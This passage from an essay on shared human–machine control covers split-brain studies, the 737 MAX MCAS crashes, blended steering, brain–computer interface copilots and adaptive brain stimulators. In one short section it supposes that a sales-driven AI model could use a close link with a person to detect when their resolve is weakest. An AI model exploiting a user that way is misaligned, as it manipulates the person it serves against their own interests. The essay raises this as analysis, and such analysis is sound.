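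It's less clear that the hands were pursuing rival goals. Mark discusses the explanation that the injury leaves two independent units, each able to plan and perceive, which may fight for control of the body. But he also suggests that the silent hemisphere may be reacting impulsively to movements the other one starts, without working out what the patient needs. A hand that reverses whatever the other has just done isn't aiming for any particular outcome. It would have opened the wardrobe if MS's right hand had closed it. To have a goal of its own in the sense relevant to control, the left hand would have had to keep the wardrobe shut whatever the right hand did.

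*Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* (Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues, 2008) describes a stranger case. The patient's right hand would carry out a requested action with the left hand's help. Once the action was finished, the left hand would start to undo it, and the right hand would help. Then the original action would begin again. Control of both hands seems to have passed back and forth, rather as if someone were flipping Dennett's switch. If each hemisphere had been using its own hand to pursue its own goal, the hands should have fought throughout.

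### One agent or two

Outside the laboratory, most split-brain patients behave like one person and report feeling no different after the operation. Anyone who accepts Sperry's view that they have two minds has to explain why those minds so rarely interfere with each other. Part of the explanation may be that one of them usually wins. Experiments on some early patients found that the speaking hemisphere dominated control of the body most of the time.

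Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, instead argue that there was only ever one agent. They tested two patients after surgery that had completely cut the corpus callosum. As in earlier studies, the patients couldn't compare an object on the left of their visual field with one on the right. But wherever an object appeared, they could report that it was there and, well above chance, locate and identify it. They did this equally well with either hand or by speaking, even when they were highly confident of having seen the object. Under the classic account, the left hand should have done better with objects on the left, and speech with objects on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

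Critics reply that two agents could produce the same results by giving each other cues. One hemisphere can make a small eye or facial movement that shows the other where something appeared, and an observer might not notice. Mark cites a split-brain patient who named a colour wrongly, shook his head, and then changed his answer. In 1982, MacKay and MacKay got a patient to give such cues deliberately. They flashed a digit to his right hemisphere, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the digit was higher or lower than his guess. This procedure can identify any of the ten digits in at most four guesses. The experiment may not prove that he had two minds, since he may have known the digit and only needed help finding the word.

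The new German patients make the one-agent view harder to defend. Bekir and colleagues tested three people with a completely cut corpus callosum and found clear disconnection in all of them, with no behavioural evidence of unified motor control. Miller reports in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a set of symposium abstracts, that some patients also did a computerised version of Pinto's task while he tracked their eye movements. He reports that this also showed no sign of a unified control system. Edward de Haan, who worked on the 2017 study, still defends its interpretation in the same symposium, but more cautiously, now concluding that the operation "does not necessarily" create two conscious agents.

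Both groups may have described their own patients correctly. Pinto's patients had surgery decades earlier, and Discover reports that his team acknowledged the patients' brains might have found ways to reintegrate information since then. The three German patients were all less than three years past their operations. Some of the German tests involved only a handful of trials, and one patient, NR, followed spoken commands about equally well with both hands.

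Researchers have proposed a more direct test, which would ask both hemispheres at once to choose freely among four options and read each choice from a brain scan. If the choices were unrelated, there would probably be two agents. Matching choices would not prove that there was only one, because Hubert and Yorick, before they diverged, would have chosen the same option every time without any connection between them.

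### How much has to pass between the hemispheres

One of the German patients, BT, was supposed to have a complete callosotomy at 22. During the operation an artery became congested, and the surgeon stopped with about a centimetre of fibres left at the back, in the splenium. Because those fibres are thought to carry mainly visual information, Bekir and colleagues expected BT to integrate vision and little else.

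In one of their tests, the experimenter touched a finger on one of the patient's hands and the patient had to indicate the matching finger on the other. The three patients with complete callosotomies got this right in 3 of 8, 4 of 30 and 0 of 3 trials, no better than guessing, although they mostly succeeded when they could respond with the hand that had been touched. BT got 10 out of 10 in both conditions and showed no sign of disconnection on any of the other tasks. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Patients with partial callosotomies, including one with only a centimetre of splenium, had widespread coordination between the hemispheres, while those with complete callosotomies had widespread disruption.

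The important variable therefore seems to be bandwidth, or how much information passes between the two controllers. Its effect isn't proportional, since losing most of the fibres made no detectable difference to BT, whereas losing all of them made a large difference to the others. Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold. Christof Koch, another speaker at the 2026 symposium, expects a sharp one. He works on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The theory implies that as a surgeon cuts, severing a few more fibres will at some point turn one mind into two.

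Koch thinks the German results support this. But comparing one patient who has a centimetre of fibres with three who have none can't show whether the change in between is sudden or merely steep. Time since surgery is another possible explanation. BT took these tests about six years after his surgery, whereas some earlier patients with only the splenium left had shown partial disconnection when researchers tested them within six months. Miller suspects that the brain reorganises in the first year, and has begun to follow patients over time to find out.

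Counting fibres also leaves out other routes between the hemispheres. People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection syndrome, probably because their brains develop differently from the start. Cues like the pointing hand carry very little information. They can be enough to settle on a digit, but would be much less useful for steering a car, where the answer has to arrive before the next bend. Dennett's narrator has a similar problem, since he can barely follow a moving object with his eyes once his brain and body are more than a few miles apart.

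Shared input can make two controllers look connected when they aren't. Another study presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society scanned eight split-brain patients at rest and during 15 minutes of film. Some of their movement and sensation networks had still appeared coordinated across the hemispheres, and the researchers wanted to know whether outside signals could produce that appearance without direct communication. Hubert and Yorick produced matching outputs for years without communicating because they received the same inputs, and neither could correct the other once an error crept in.

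### From two hemispheres to a person and an AI

Dennett's point about connection applies fairly directly to AI systems. The diet assistant can order a pizza only because it has access to a payment account. Who controls each action depends on who has access to the means to carry it out, whether or not the user's and the assistant's goals agree.

The argument about bandwidth applies less well to a person and an AI system. Two hemispheres share a body and a past, so they have mostly the same interests. If a person is hungry, one meal satisfies both. When their actions clash, sharing information may be enough to resolve the conflict, because neither then has much reason to oppose the other. An AI system that a company trained to sell meals doesn't share the person's stake in their own health. A better connection could clear up a misunderstanding between them, but if the system's final goal is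 sales, it would also help the system detect more accurately when the person's resolve is weakest.

Even Dennett's two copies remain rivals after they make contact. The new controller now knows that the other exists and sympathises with him, but still proposes a coin toss because both may want the same body. They still need a settlement, although knowing about each other makes a fair one possible.

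A close enough connection might change the goals themselves, since brains reorganise and an AI system that learns from a person for years might come to share their goals. That would also support the claim that a fast enough implant would make an AI feel like part of oneself. But BT's case is weak evidence that this would happen, because his hemispheres had worked as one brain for 22 years before the operation. The remaining fibres had only to preserve or restore an existing unity, and nothing in his case suggests that a connection could create one between two systems with separate origins. If the goals did converge, it might be because the person's had changed, as Otto's did when he came to love the gallery.

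Differences in ability create another problem. The scientists built Hubert to run at exactly Yorick's speed, and two human hemispheres are fairly evenly matched, but an AI system may produce plans much faster than a person can examine them. A faster link would then deliver more than the person could use. The person might sincerely explain an action without knowing what had produced it, as TJ seems to have done with the blocks.

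## Aircraft and cars that share the controls with a human

Hubert and Yorick could never both move Dennett's body, because a switch connected only one of them at a time. Some aircraft and cars keep a human and an automatic controller connected at the same time. A pilot and a computer can move the same part of an aeroplane's tail, and a driver and a motor can turn the same steering wheel. These automatic controllers are much simpler than present AI systems. They follow fixed rules, as Xu says of machines before AI, though they also act without waiting for instructions. They are included because they provide the clearest record of a human and an automatic controller giving opposing commands. Flight recorders log what each one did, second by second.

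### What MCAS was for

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the pilots were struggling against software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), without MCAS the control column would have felt lighter near a stall than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by pushing the nose down when the angle of attack was high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, says Boeing also wanted MCAS to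 make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

Pilots raise the nose by pulling the column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. To avoid pulling constantly, they also "trim" the aircraft using switches on the control wheel. These run a motor that tilts the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing that holds the elevators. MCAS used the same motor and worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up.

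Three design decisions turned out to be important. Boeing fitted two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. Boeing also raised the limit on each MCAS command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected commands could use up the whole range. Finally, pulling the column on other 737s stops any nose-down trim, an override that a pilot would use by instinct. Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active, since MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling.

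### Lion Air 610

The day before the first crash, an engineer replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS lowered the nose 12 times in the about 3 minutes and 40 seconds the crew took to find a remedy. They disconnected the trim motor with two cutout switches, trimmed by turning a wheel by hand, and landed safely in Jakarta. They left both the switches and the stick shaker, which had been vibrating the column to warn of a stall, out of their report.

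Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, 29 October 2018, as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started at once. When the crew retracted the flaps, automatic trim lowered the nose for ten seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and asked for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS from operating. But the crew later retracted the flaps a second time, and KNKT's timeline lists 26 automatic nose-down commands in the remaining six and a half minutes of the flight.

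On one occasion MCAS lowered the nose for six seconds, and the captain interrupted it by trimming up for seven seconds and then for one more. Using the trim switch reset the software, but the faulty sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS started again five seconds after he let go. He kept countering MCAS this way for more than five minutes, mostly holding the trim above 5 units on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down.

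Then he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer had been reading checklists and talking to air traffic control, and the timeline mentions no explanation of what the captain had been doing with the trim. The first officer's corrections were shorter:

| Start of automatic trim (UTC) | Nose-down trim by the software | First officer's nose-up trim before the next command | Lowest trim position | Recorded pull on the column |
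|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

The aircraft was trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and nose-up for 10. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 lb, but the first officer still could not hold altitude. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

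According to KNKT, the crew could have recovered by using the cutout switches, by holding the trim switch long enough to undo each MCAS command completely, or by no longer using the electric trim, since MCAS would then not have reset. Brief corrections were the worst response, because each one left the nose lower than before and allowed another MCAS command.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and trim away any force they felt. The captain pulled the column in less than two seconds when the nose first dropped, but he didn't use the trim switch until the automatic trim had stopped, ten seconds after it started. The second time, he took eight seconds. Boeing's simulator tests had not covered the full 2.5 degrees or repeated commands. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, and the crew were also dealing with a stall warning, disagreeing airspeeds and a series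 of new headings from controllers.

### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian account, describes how the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 stopped MCAS but still lost the aircraft.

Shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after 32 seconds. Four seconds later MCAS ran for the first time. It ran again 22 seconds after that, and this time the captain cut it short with a nine-second correction. The first officer suggested the cutout switches and the captain agreed. A third MCAS command followed, but the stabiliser didn't move.

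By then the trim was at 2.3 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off. The switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as the software's, so the stabiliser stayed where it was. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. The crew held the nose up for about two and a half minutes by pulling back on the controls with an average force of 94 lb, while the aircraft flew faster than its maximum operating speed.

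The override had stopped MCAS from acting but had not reversed its earlier trim changes. The pilots then turned the switches back on, presumably to regain electric trim, and made two short corrections. About five seconds later, MCAS ran a fourth time and moved the trim from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft dived, and all 157 people on board died.

### A disagreement about the state of the aircraft

In both crashes, the pilots and the software gave opposite commands for much the same purpose. MCAS acted to lower the angle of attack whenever its sensor showed a high one, which the pilots would also have wanted if the angle had really been high. The conflict was over the state of the aircraft, much as the dieter and the assistant could disagree about whether one pizza protects the diet. MCAS had no goal as broad as safe flight, and it had no rule for weighing a stall against hitting the ground.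 But no part of it had a crash as its goal, and a correct sensor reading would have ended the conflict.

The aircraft already had the information needed to settle the matter, since the right-hand sensor disagreed with the left on both flights. Boeing had intended every MAX to have an alert for this, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. MCAS also had no way of learning from the pilots. A human colleague who saw the captain repeatedly reverse the same action would probably have asked why, but each reversal made MCAS reset and check the same faulty sensor again.

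On Lion Air 610, control of the stabiliser changed every few seconds, depending on whether the captain or the automated system had acted last. The captain had enough action control to keep flying as long as he fully corrected every automatic command, and he could have stopped those commands with the cutout switches. He never used the switches, which supports Woods's point about the computer consultant, that someone may have the authority to override a machine without knowing enough to exercise that authority.

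The 737 MAX returned to service in November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months, with changes to each part of this conflict. MCAS now compares the two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because there is no safe way to tell from two readings which one is wrong. It acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it. It must also stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone, a limit that Boeing had promised in 2019. The FAA also required that safety after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly a crew carried out a procedure, the assumption that had failed on Lion Air 610.

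### Sharing a steering wheel

In haptic shared control, a driver and an automatic controller both apply torque (turning force) to the same steering wheel. The controller calculates a path, usually along the lane, and a motor turns the wheel towards it. If the car drifts left, the driver feels a pull to the right. The wheel turns according to the sum of the two torques, so the driver can let it move or hold it still.

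The driver therefore feels a disagreement as it begins. The Lion Air pilots felt one only after the stabiliser had moved, because, as KNKT found, they were reacting to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS itself.

Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested the idea in *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012) by comparing how 42 people of varying age and driving experience took curves in a fixed-base driving simulator with and without the motor's help. With help, the car's peak sideways error was 11% smaller and drivers reversed the wheel's direction 16% less often. The controller alone reduced the error by 35%, but left the driver only supervising. On an ordinary curve, the driver and the controller have the same goal of staying in the lane, so these results are better evidence about cooperation than about conflict.

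### Why averaging can fail

A computer can also combine the two commands before they reach the car's wheels. The simplest rule is linear blending:

u = (1−a)·u_human + a·u_machine

Here u is the steering angle the car receives, and a is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. If the driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 14 degrees left, an equal blend gives 12, which is probably fine.

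Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 20 degrees left and the system steers 20 degrees right. Either command alone would avoid the obstacle. Counting left as positive, an equal blend gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0, so the car drives straight into it.

Unequal shares don't help much. If the car needs at least 15 degrees of steering to get past, it hits the obstacle whenever the machine's share is between one-eighth and seven-eighths. The rule fails even though both parties have the same goal of missing the obstacle, because it assumes that anything between two good commands is also good. A better rule would choose which side to pass on before averaging, but one party would then have to give up its plan.

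Haptic control has the same problem, because equal and opposite torques also leave the wheel straight. Its advantage is that the driver or the automation can detect the resistance and yield, if there is time.

### Steering as a game

Linear blending takes the two commands as given. But a driver who feels the wheel pull right may push harder to the left, and a well-designed controller may anticipate this. Game-theoretic steering models represent both reactions. Each side tries to keep the car on its own preferred path without too much effort, and chooses its steering by predicting what the other will do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of the Steering Interaction Between a Human Driver and a Vehicle Collision Avoidance Controller* (Na and Cole, 2015) compares several versions in which the two sides choose independently, one in which one side leads and the other responds, and one in which they cooperate.

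A small example shows how such a game works. Let h be the driver's contribution to the steering angle and m the machine's, so that the car steers at h + m. The driver wants 20 degrees left and the machine 20 degrees right. Each side minimises the squared distance from its target plus the squared size of its own contribution, weighted by how costly effort is to it:

- Driver: (h + m − 20)² + r_h·h²
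- Machine: (h + m + 20)² + r_m·m²

At the Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its contribution alone. If both effort weights are 1, the driver contributes 20 degrees left, the machine contributes 20 degrees right, and the car goes straight. If both weights fall to 0.1, each side pushes ten times harder and the car still goes straight. Predicting the opponent correctly has only made each side push harder against the other.

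The result changes when effort carries less weight for one side. With the driver's weight at 1 and the machine's at 0.25, the driver pushes 30 degrees left, the machine pushes 40 degrees right, and the car turns 10 degrees right. The car ends up closer to the target of the side with the lower weight. In a real car, that side would tend to be the motor, since it doesn't get tired, unless its designers limit its force.

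These costs leave out the obstacle. If the human and the automation also assign a large penalty to a collision, each does better by passing the obstacle on its less preferred side than by hitting it, so going left together and going right together can both be stable outcomes. The danger is then that each acts as if the other will give way. If one commits early and visibly, the other can follow.

All this depends on each side having a good model of the other. MCAS did not predict pilots' behavior in flight, but its designers wrote its reset rule on the assumption that pilots would use the trim switches to return the aircraft all the way to neutral. Pilots did not consistently do so, and the rule, which would have been tolerable if they had, was disastrous.

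### Limits, forces and handovers

Limiting the machine's authority protects the person when the machine is wrong but makes it less useful when it is right. A steering motor too weak to push an attentive driver off the road may also be too weak to swerve around something the driver hasn't seen. Designers have to decide which error is more likely and which is worse, and the answer may differ between a trained pilot and a tired driver. Limiting each command is also not enough if commands can accumulate, as they did with MCAS.

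A designer can instead let the machine act freely but keep its force low enough for the person to overpower. The person can then override the machine without having to find a switch. But how much force people can overpower depends on how long they must keep it up. US rules allow a force of up to 75 lb on the column for a short time with both hands, but only 10 lb for a long time. The Ethiopian crew pulled with an average of 94 lb for minutes. The person also has to realise that they should push back, which is harder if the machine is usually right.

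Explicit handover puts one party in charge at a time, so the system doesn't average conflicting steering inputs. Its weakness is that control can pass to someone who doesn't understand the situation. On Ethiopian 302, the autopilot returned control to the captain just before MCAS began to act, without warning him that it would. Handover between humans can have the same problem. On Lion Air 610, the first officer took the controls but lacked the habit of making the long corrections that had kept the aircraft in the air. Handover works best when there is time to explain what has been happening. A driver with an obstacle two seconds ahead doesn't have that time, so the car needs a rule set in advance for who steers.

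## Brain implants that guess an intention, give warnings or adjust mood

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, estimates what the person is trying to do, and translates this into commands for a device such as a cursor or a robotic arm. The automatic controller in an aircraft or a car can measure what the human is doing, because a pilot pulls a column and a driver turns a wheel. If a BCI translates brain activity wrongly, the device can act against the person's wishes while appearing to follow their command.

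Some of these devices affect a person more directly than others. An AI copilot for a BCI helps steer something outside the body. A seizure-warning implant gives its user information about their own brain, which they can act on or ignore. An adaptive brain stimulator changes brain activity without the user approving each change.

### Copilots that infer a goal

To move a cursor with one common kind of BCI, the user imagines moving part of their body. A program called a decoder finds the matching pattern in the recording of brain activity and turns it into a movement on the screen. Decoding can work very well when the electrodes are inside the brain. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man left paralysed and barely able to speak by the disease ALS. He used such an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. The system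 decoded the words he was trying to say, and he communicated 183,060 sentences this way, rating 92% of them as at least mostly correct.

Unlike implants, electrodes on the scalp don't need surgery, but they pick up a much poorer signal. In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* an AI copilot they had built to compensate for this. Their participants wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), but a copilot could assist the user of an implant in much the same way.

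The system consists of a decoder and a copilot. The decoder uses a neural network to extract useful features from the EEG and passes them to a Kalman filter, which predicts the next movement from earlier ones and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The copilot then tries to infer the movement's goal. According to Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, it uses information about the surroundings, such as a video feed of the robotic arm, as well as the nature of the task and the user's actions so far. In this design, which engineers call shared autonomy, the machine infers a person's goal and adds its own inputs to help reach it.

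UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the university's account, describes tests with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. Everyone was faster with the AI copilot. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that the rate at which participants hit the cursor targets rose 2.1-fold for those without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. He couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot, but with it he had a success rate of 93% and could finish in about six and a half minutes.

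### What happens when the guess is wrong

Copilots infer goals in various ways, but Bayes's rule shows the basic logic. Suppose a screen has one target on the left and one on the right, and the copilot starts with even odds. It then detects a movement that is four times likelier if the user wants the left target, say with a probability of 0.4 against 0.1. The probability that the user wants the left target is now

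P(left | movement) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8

The copilot estimates an 80% chance that the user wants to move the cursor left and starts helping to move it that way. If its probabilities are accurate, it will be right in four out of five such cases.

In the fifth case, the user wants the right-hand target and tries to pull the cursor back when they see it moving left. If the decoded movement is four times as likely when the user wants the right-hand target as when they want the left-hand one, the odds return to even. A second correction of the same strength raises the copilot's estimate for the right-hand target to 80%. The user therefore needs two clear commands to reverse the effect of one ambiguous command, and the cursor may still be drifting left in the meantime. If the copilot had been set to commit to a target at 80%, no later command would have made any difference.

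Using the user's past choices can make this worse. If the user has chosen the left target nine times out of ten, the copilot may start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the left. A movement that favours the right target by 4 to 1 changes those odds to 9 to 4, which still gives the left target a 69% probability. The copilot would then steer against the clearest evidence of what the user wanted at that moment. The diet assistant's long record of takeaway orders caused the same problem. Past choices improve the copilot's guesses on average, but the errors come when the user wants something unusual.

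The calculation also assumes that the user wants one of the two targets. If someone wanted to leave the cursor in the middle or draw a circle with it, the system would still help move it towards the left or right target, because the probabilities of the two targets have to add up to one. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists unknown targets as a subject for future work on the UCLA system.

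All these errors are misreadings, which a clearer signal from the user should correct. But people rely on a copilot because they can't easily produce clear signals, so those who need the most help are also the least able to correct its mistakes. A copilot could compensate by waiting for more evidence before it acts, or by helping only weakly at first, though either would make it somewhat slower.

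### Success is not proof of control

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), biomedical engineer Eduardo Fernández said that the UCLA study's copilot reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user. He cautioned that only one patient had taken part and that the tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

The success rates can't establish his claim about control. In both tasks the researchers set the goal, and the participants tried to reach it. A copilot that ignored the brain signal and moved each block to its set position from a list would succeed every time, and a participant trying to do the same thing might not notice that their efforts had no effect. A better test would let participants choose a target privately, or change their minds halfway, and check whether the cursor follows. Feeding the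 copilot meaningless signals would show how much it can achieve without the person.

A low share of the steering need not mean a lack of control, though. Some systems wait for the user to produce a particular mental state and then carry out a whole pre-programmed action, such as reaching for a cup. The person chooses to start and the robot does the rest, rather as a taxi passenger chooses the destination. If the arm reliably fetches what they want, they have goal control, even though they have no say in the angle of the wrist. The paralysed participant in the UCLA study had no way to move the blocks with the BCI alone. A copilot that moved them where he chose would have given him control he didn't have before. (Simply averaging his commands with the copilot's, as in linear blending, could still send the arm between two blocks.)

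People also seem to care about being in control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users preferred to have more control, even though highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control through a brain interface. They may have wanted to be able to correct mistakes, or they may have liked doing the task themselves, and either would be a good reason.

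### Feeling like the one who acts

Users' own accounts may not show whether they were in control, because what they report is their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who performs an action, and this feeling can differ from the control they actually had.

Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had tried BCIs for painting, email, games or moving a robotic arm. Two had implants and the rest used devices outside the skull. Eight of the nine had managed to operate their device, and all eight felt that they were the ones acting. One of them, Karl, attributed this to the device's high success rate. Walter estimated that his device carried out his commands about 95% of the time, and he still felt that he was the active one when it did something else.

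When something went wrong, Walter was annoyed with himself and assumed he hadn't concentrated properly. Wolfgang reasoned that a computer doesn't make mistakes on purpose, so the fault must be his. He later said that the measurement might have been poor, or the computer might have had too little time. The two people with implants were more willing to blame the equipment. Nicole said that when training went badly, the technical team usually had to look for a fault in the training, the hardware or the software, because her brain was doing what it was supposed to.

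Often nobody knew what had caused an error, so some of those who blamed themselves may have been right. But Walter and Wolfgang felt responsible for errors that the machine could equally well have made. Conversely, Kögel and colleagues also noticed that users would describe a success as something they had done and a failure as something that had happened, which may reflect an "illusion of control".

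Users who blame themselves for a decoder's error can lose some of their actual control, because getting annoyed can lead them to cause the next error. Robert found that if he worried about why an answer had come out wrong, the next one went wrong too. Rudi said he had to suppress all emotion during training because being upset would have affected the signal.

If success produces the feeling of agency, a good copilot should strengthen that feeling even as it takes over more of the work. The interviews didn't test this, but it follows fairly naturally from what Karl said. If so, users of the best copilots would be the least likely to notice how much the machine contributes. Conversely, someone who triggers a robotic arm and then watches it fetch the cup they chose might have goal control without feeling that they had done anything.

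A few users went further and came to feel the machine was part of them. On her second day of training, Nicole went from saying she had moved the robotic arm to saying she had moved her arm. But Neil, who also had an implant and a robotic arm, usually felt he was using a tool. Mrs Edlinger, who painted with a BCI at home, thought of hers as a friendly colleague and said it had enriched her life without changing who she was.

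### Implants that only give warnings

A seizure-warning implant leaves any action to the patient. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people who received one in the first human trial, in Australia. Medication hadn't controlled their epilepsy. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and an algorithm fitted to each patient checked the recordings for patterns that tend to come before a seizure. When it found such a pattern, a handheld unit gave a visible or audible warning so the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

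The device's effects differed a great deal from patient to patient, even though its purpose and the patients' goals seemed to give no reason for conflict. Both were to avoid harm from seizures, and the device could only inform the patients.

Four of the six patients said the implant had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 felt able to go ahead with things he wanted to do, such as playing cricket. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

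Patient 6 changed the most. At first the device was "like an alien" to her, but she grew used to it, slept better, and could bake and take a bath without fear. Eventually, she said, "it became me", and she had found herself with it. Some people who plan how to keep superintelligent AI safe hope that an implanted AI would feel like part of its user. Her case is about the best evidence for that hope, but her device had a single narrow purpose that she fully shared, and it could not act on its own.

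Patient 3 had the opposite experience. Before the trial she had more or less pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist, and had felt strange only during seizures. During the trial, she said, the unit was always beeping and always red. She felt different from other people all the time and felt she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed, as she had been at least once before.

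The device didn't prevent her from doing what she liked. Part of the problem may have been that the warning hardly ever stopped, so it couldn't help her plan her day by showing when it was safe to go out. Gilbert and colleagues put more weight on her view of herself. She didn't think of herself as epileptic, and the device's warnings were repeated evidence that she was. On this reading, the conflict was between the device's reports and what she preferred to believe. She was worse off for having the reports, though if they were accurate, it would be hard to call the device wrong.

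They use "estrangement" for both women. Patient 3's was a deterioration, with a loss of control and severe distress, while Patient 6's was restorative. They still count Patient 6's feeling that nothing could stop her as a distorted view of what she could do. That may be a little harsh on someone describing her relief at being able to have a bath, but overconfidence is a real risk, because a prediction about seizures can't justify confidence about anything else. The interviews could not settle how accurate her confidence was, and six people are too few to show how common either reaction is.

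Gilbert and colleagues suggest preparing patients for such changes before surgery. Until more is known, they think it may be acceptable to refuse the implant to people who already have difficulty reconciling their illness with their view of themselves. This rule would have protected Patient 3, but applying it strictly would be risky because it might also have excluded Patient 6, who benefited most. She had always hated her epilepsy, which had led to depression and a lot of teasing.

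### Stimulation that changes without being asked

Other epilepsy implants detect the signs of an approaching seizure and send brief pulses of electricity to the place where it starts, so the patient doesn't have to decide what to do about a warning. The review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) cites a study of 324 patients whose seizures had fallen by a median of 82% after three years.

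Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease, and experimentally some psychiatric disorders, through electrodes placed deep inside the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers constant pulses at settings a clinician chooses, while an adaptive one adjusts its own settings. It senses brain activity, decodes it to find a biomarker (a signal that tracks the patient's symptoms), compares the biomarker with a target, and changes the stimulation to bring the biomarker closer to the target. The simplest rule is a threshold. In Parkinson's disease, for example, the device can increase stimulation whenever the power of 13 to 30 hertz brain waves rises above a set level. The whole loop takes roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds.

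An adaptive stimulator makes adjustments too fast for anyone to approve each one, although a patient can refuse the treatment as a whole or switch it off. The stimulator's goal is to keep a biomarker within its limits, while the patient wants to move easily or feel well. Meeting the stimulator's goal serves the patient's only as long as the biomarker keeps tracking the symptoms.

The evidence for adaptive stimulation is much better for movement than for mood. For Parkinson's disease, Lu and Miao cite a study of five patients in which adaptive stimulation improved movement 35% more than conventional stimulation, and a study of 62 in which it controlled movement about as well as conventional stimulation, with fewer side effects. For depression, they cite one patient, who had a rapid and lasting remission.

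Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 researchers, all but one of whom worked on adaptive stimulation. Privacy was the most common concern, raised by 91%, while 65% raised the device's automatic operation and programming, and 57% raised the patient's autonomy and control over stimulation. The 57% includes some researchers who discussed autonomy and control but weren't very worried about them. One pointed out that patients in the trials could use a controller to switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any time.

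Patients can use this override only if they notice that something is wrong. Several of the researchers feared that they wouldn't, since the changes happen automatically. One proposed that the device should alert patients when it detects a symptom and is about to turn itself down, so that they could refuse. Such alerts might work for a mood that shifts over hours, but they would be unbearable from a device that adjusts itself several times a second.

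The researchers also disagreed about how much control patients should have. Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder may target part of the brain's reward system, and some thought patients would abuse the stimulation if they could turn it up. Others wanted limits on doctors, so that nobody could change a patient's settings remotely without permission.

### Patients who want less control

Patients may not want much control over a stimulator. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) asked 52 people with Parkinson's disease to rate, from 0 to 10, how much control they wanted over their stimulator's settings and how much control they felt they had over their lives. The patients answered before surgery and again three and six months afterwards.

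The researchers expected patients to report both a greater sense of control over their lives and a stronger wish to control the stimulator. Their sense of control did increase, but their wish to control the stimulator fell. Among patients whose interviews were analysed, the share giving reasons for wanting to control the device themselves fell from 49% before surgery to 31% after six months. The share giving reasons for having no control beyond the on–off switch rose from 54% to 77%. Many gave more than one kind of reason. The reasons for having no further control were that patients trusted the clinical team, were satisfied with how things were going, or feared doing harm.

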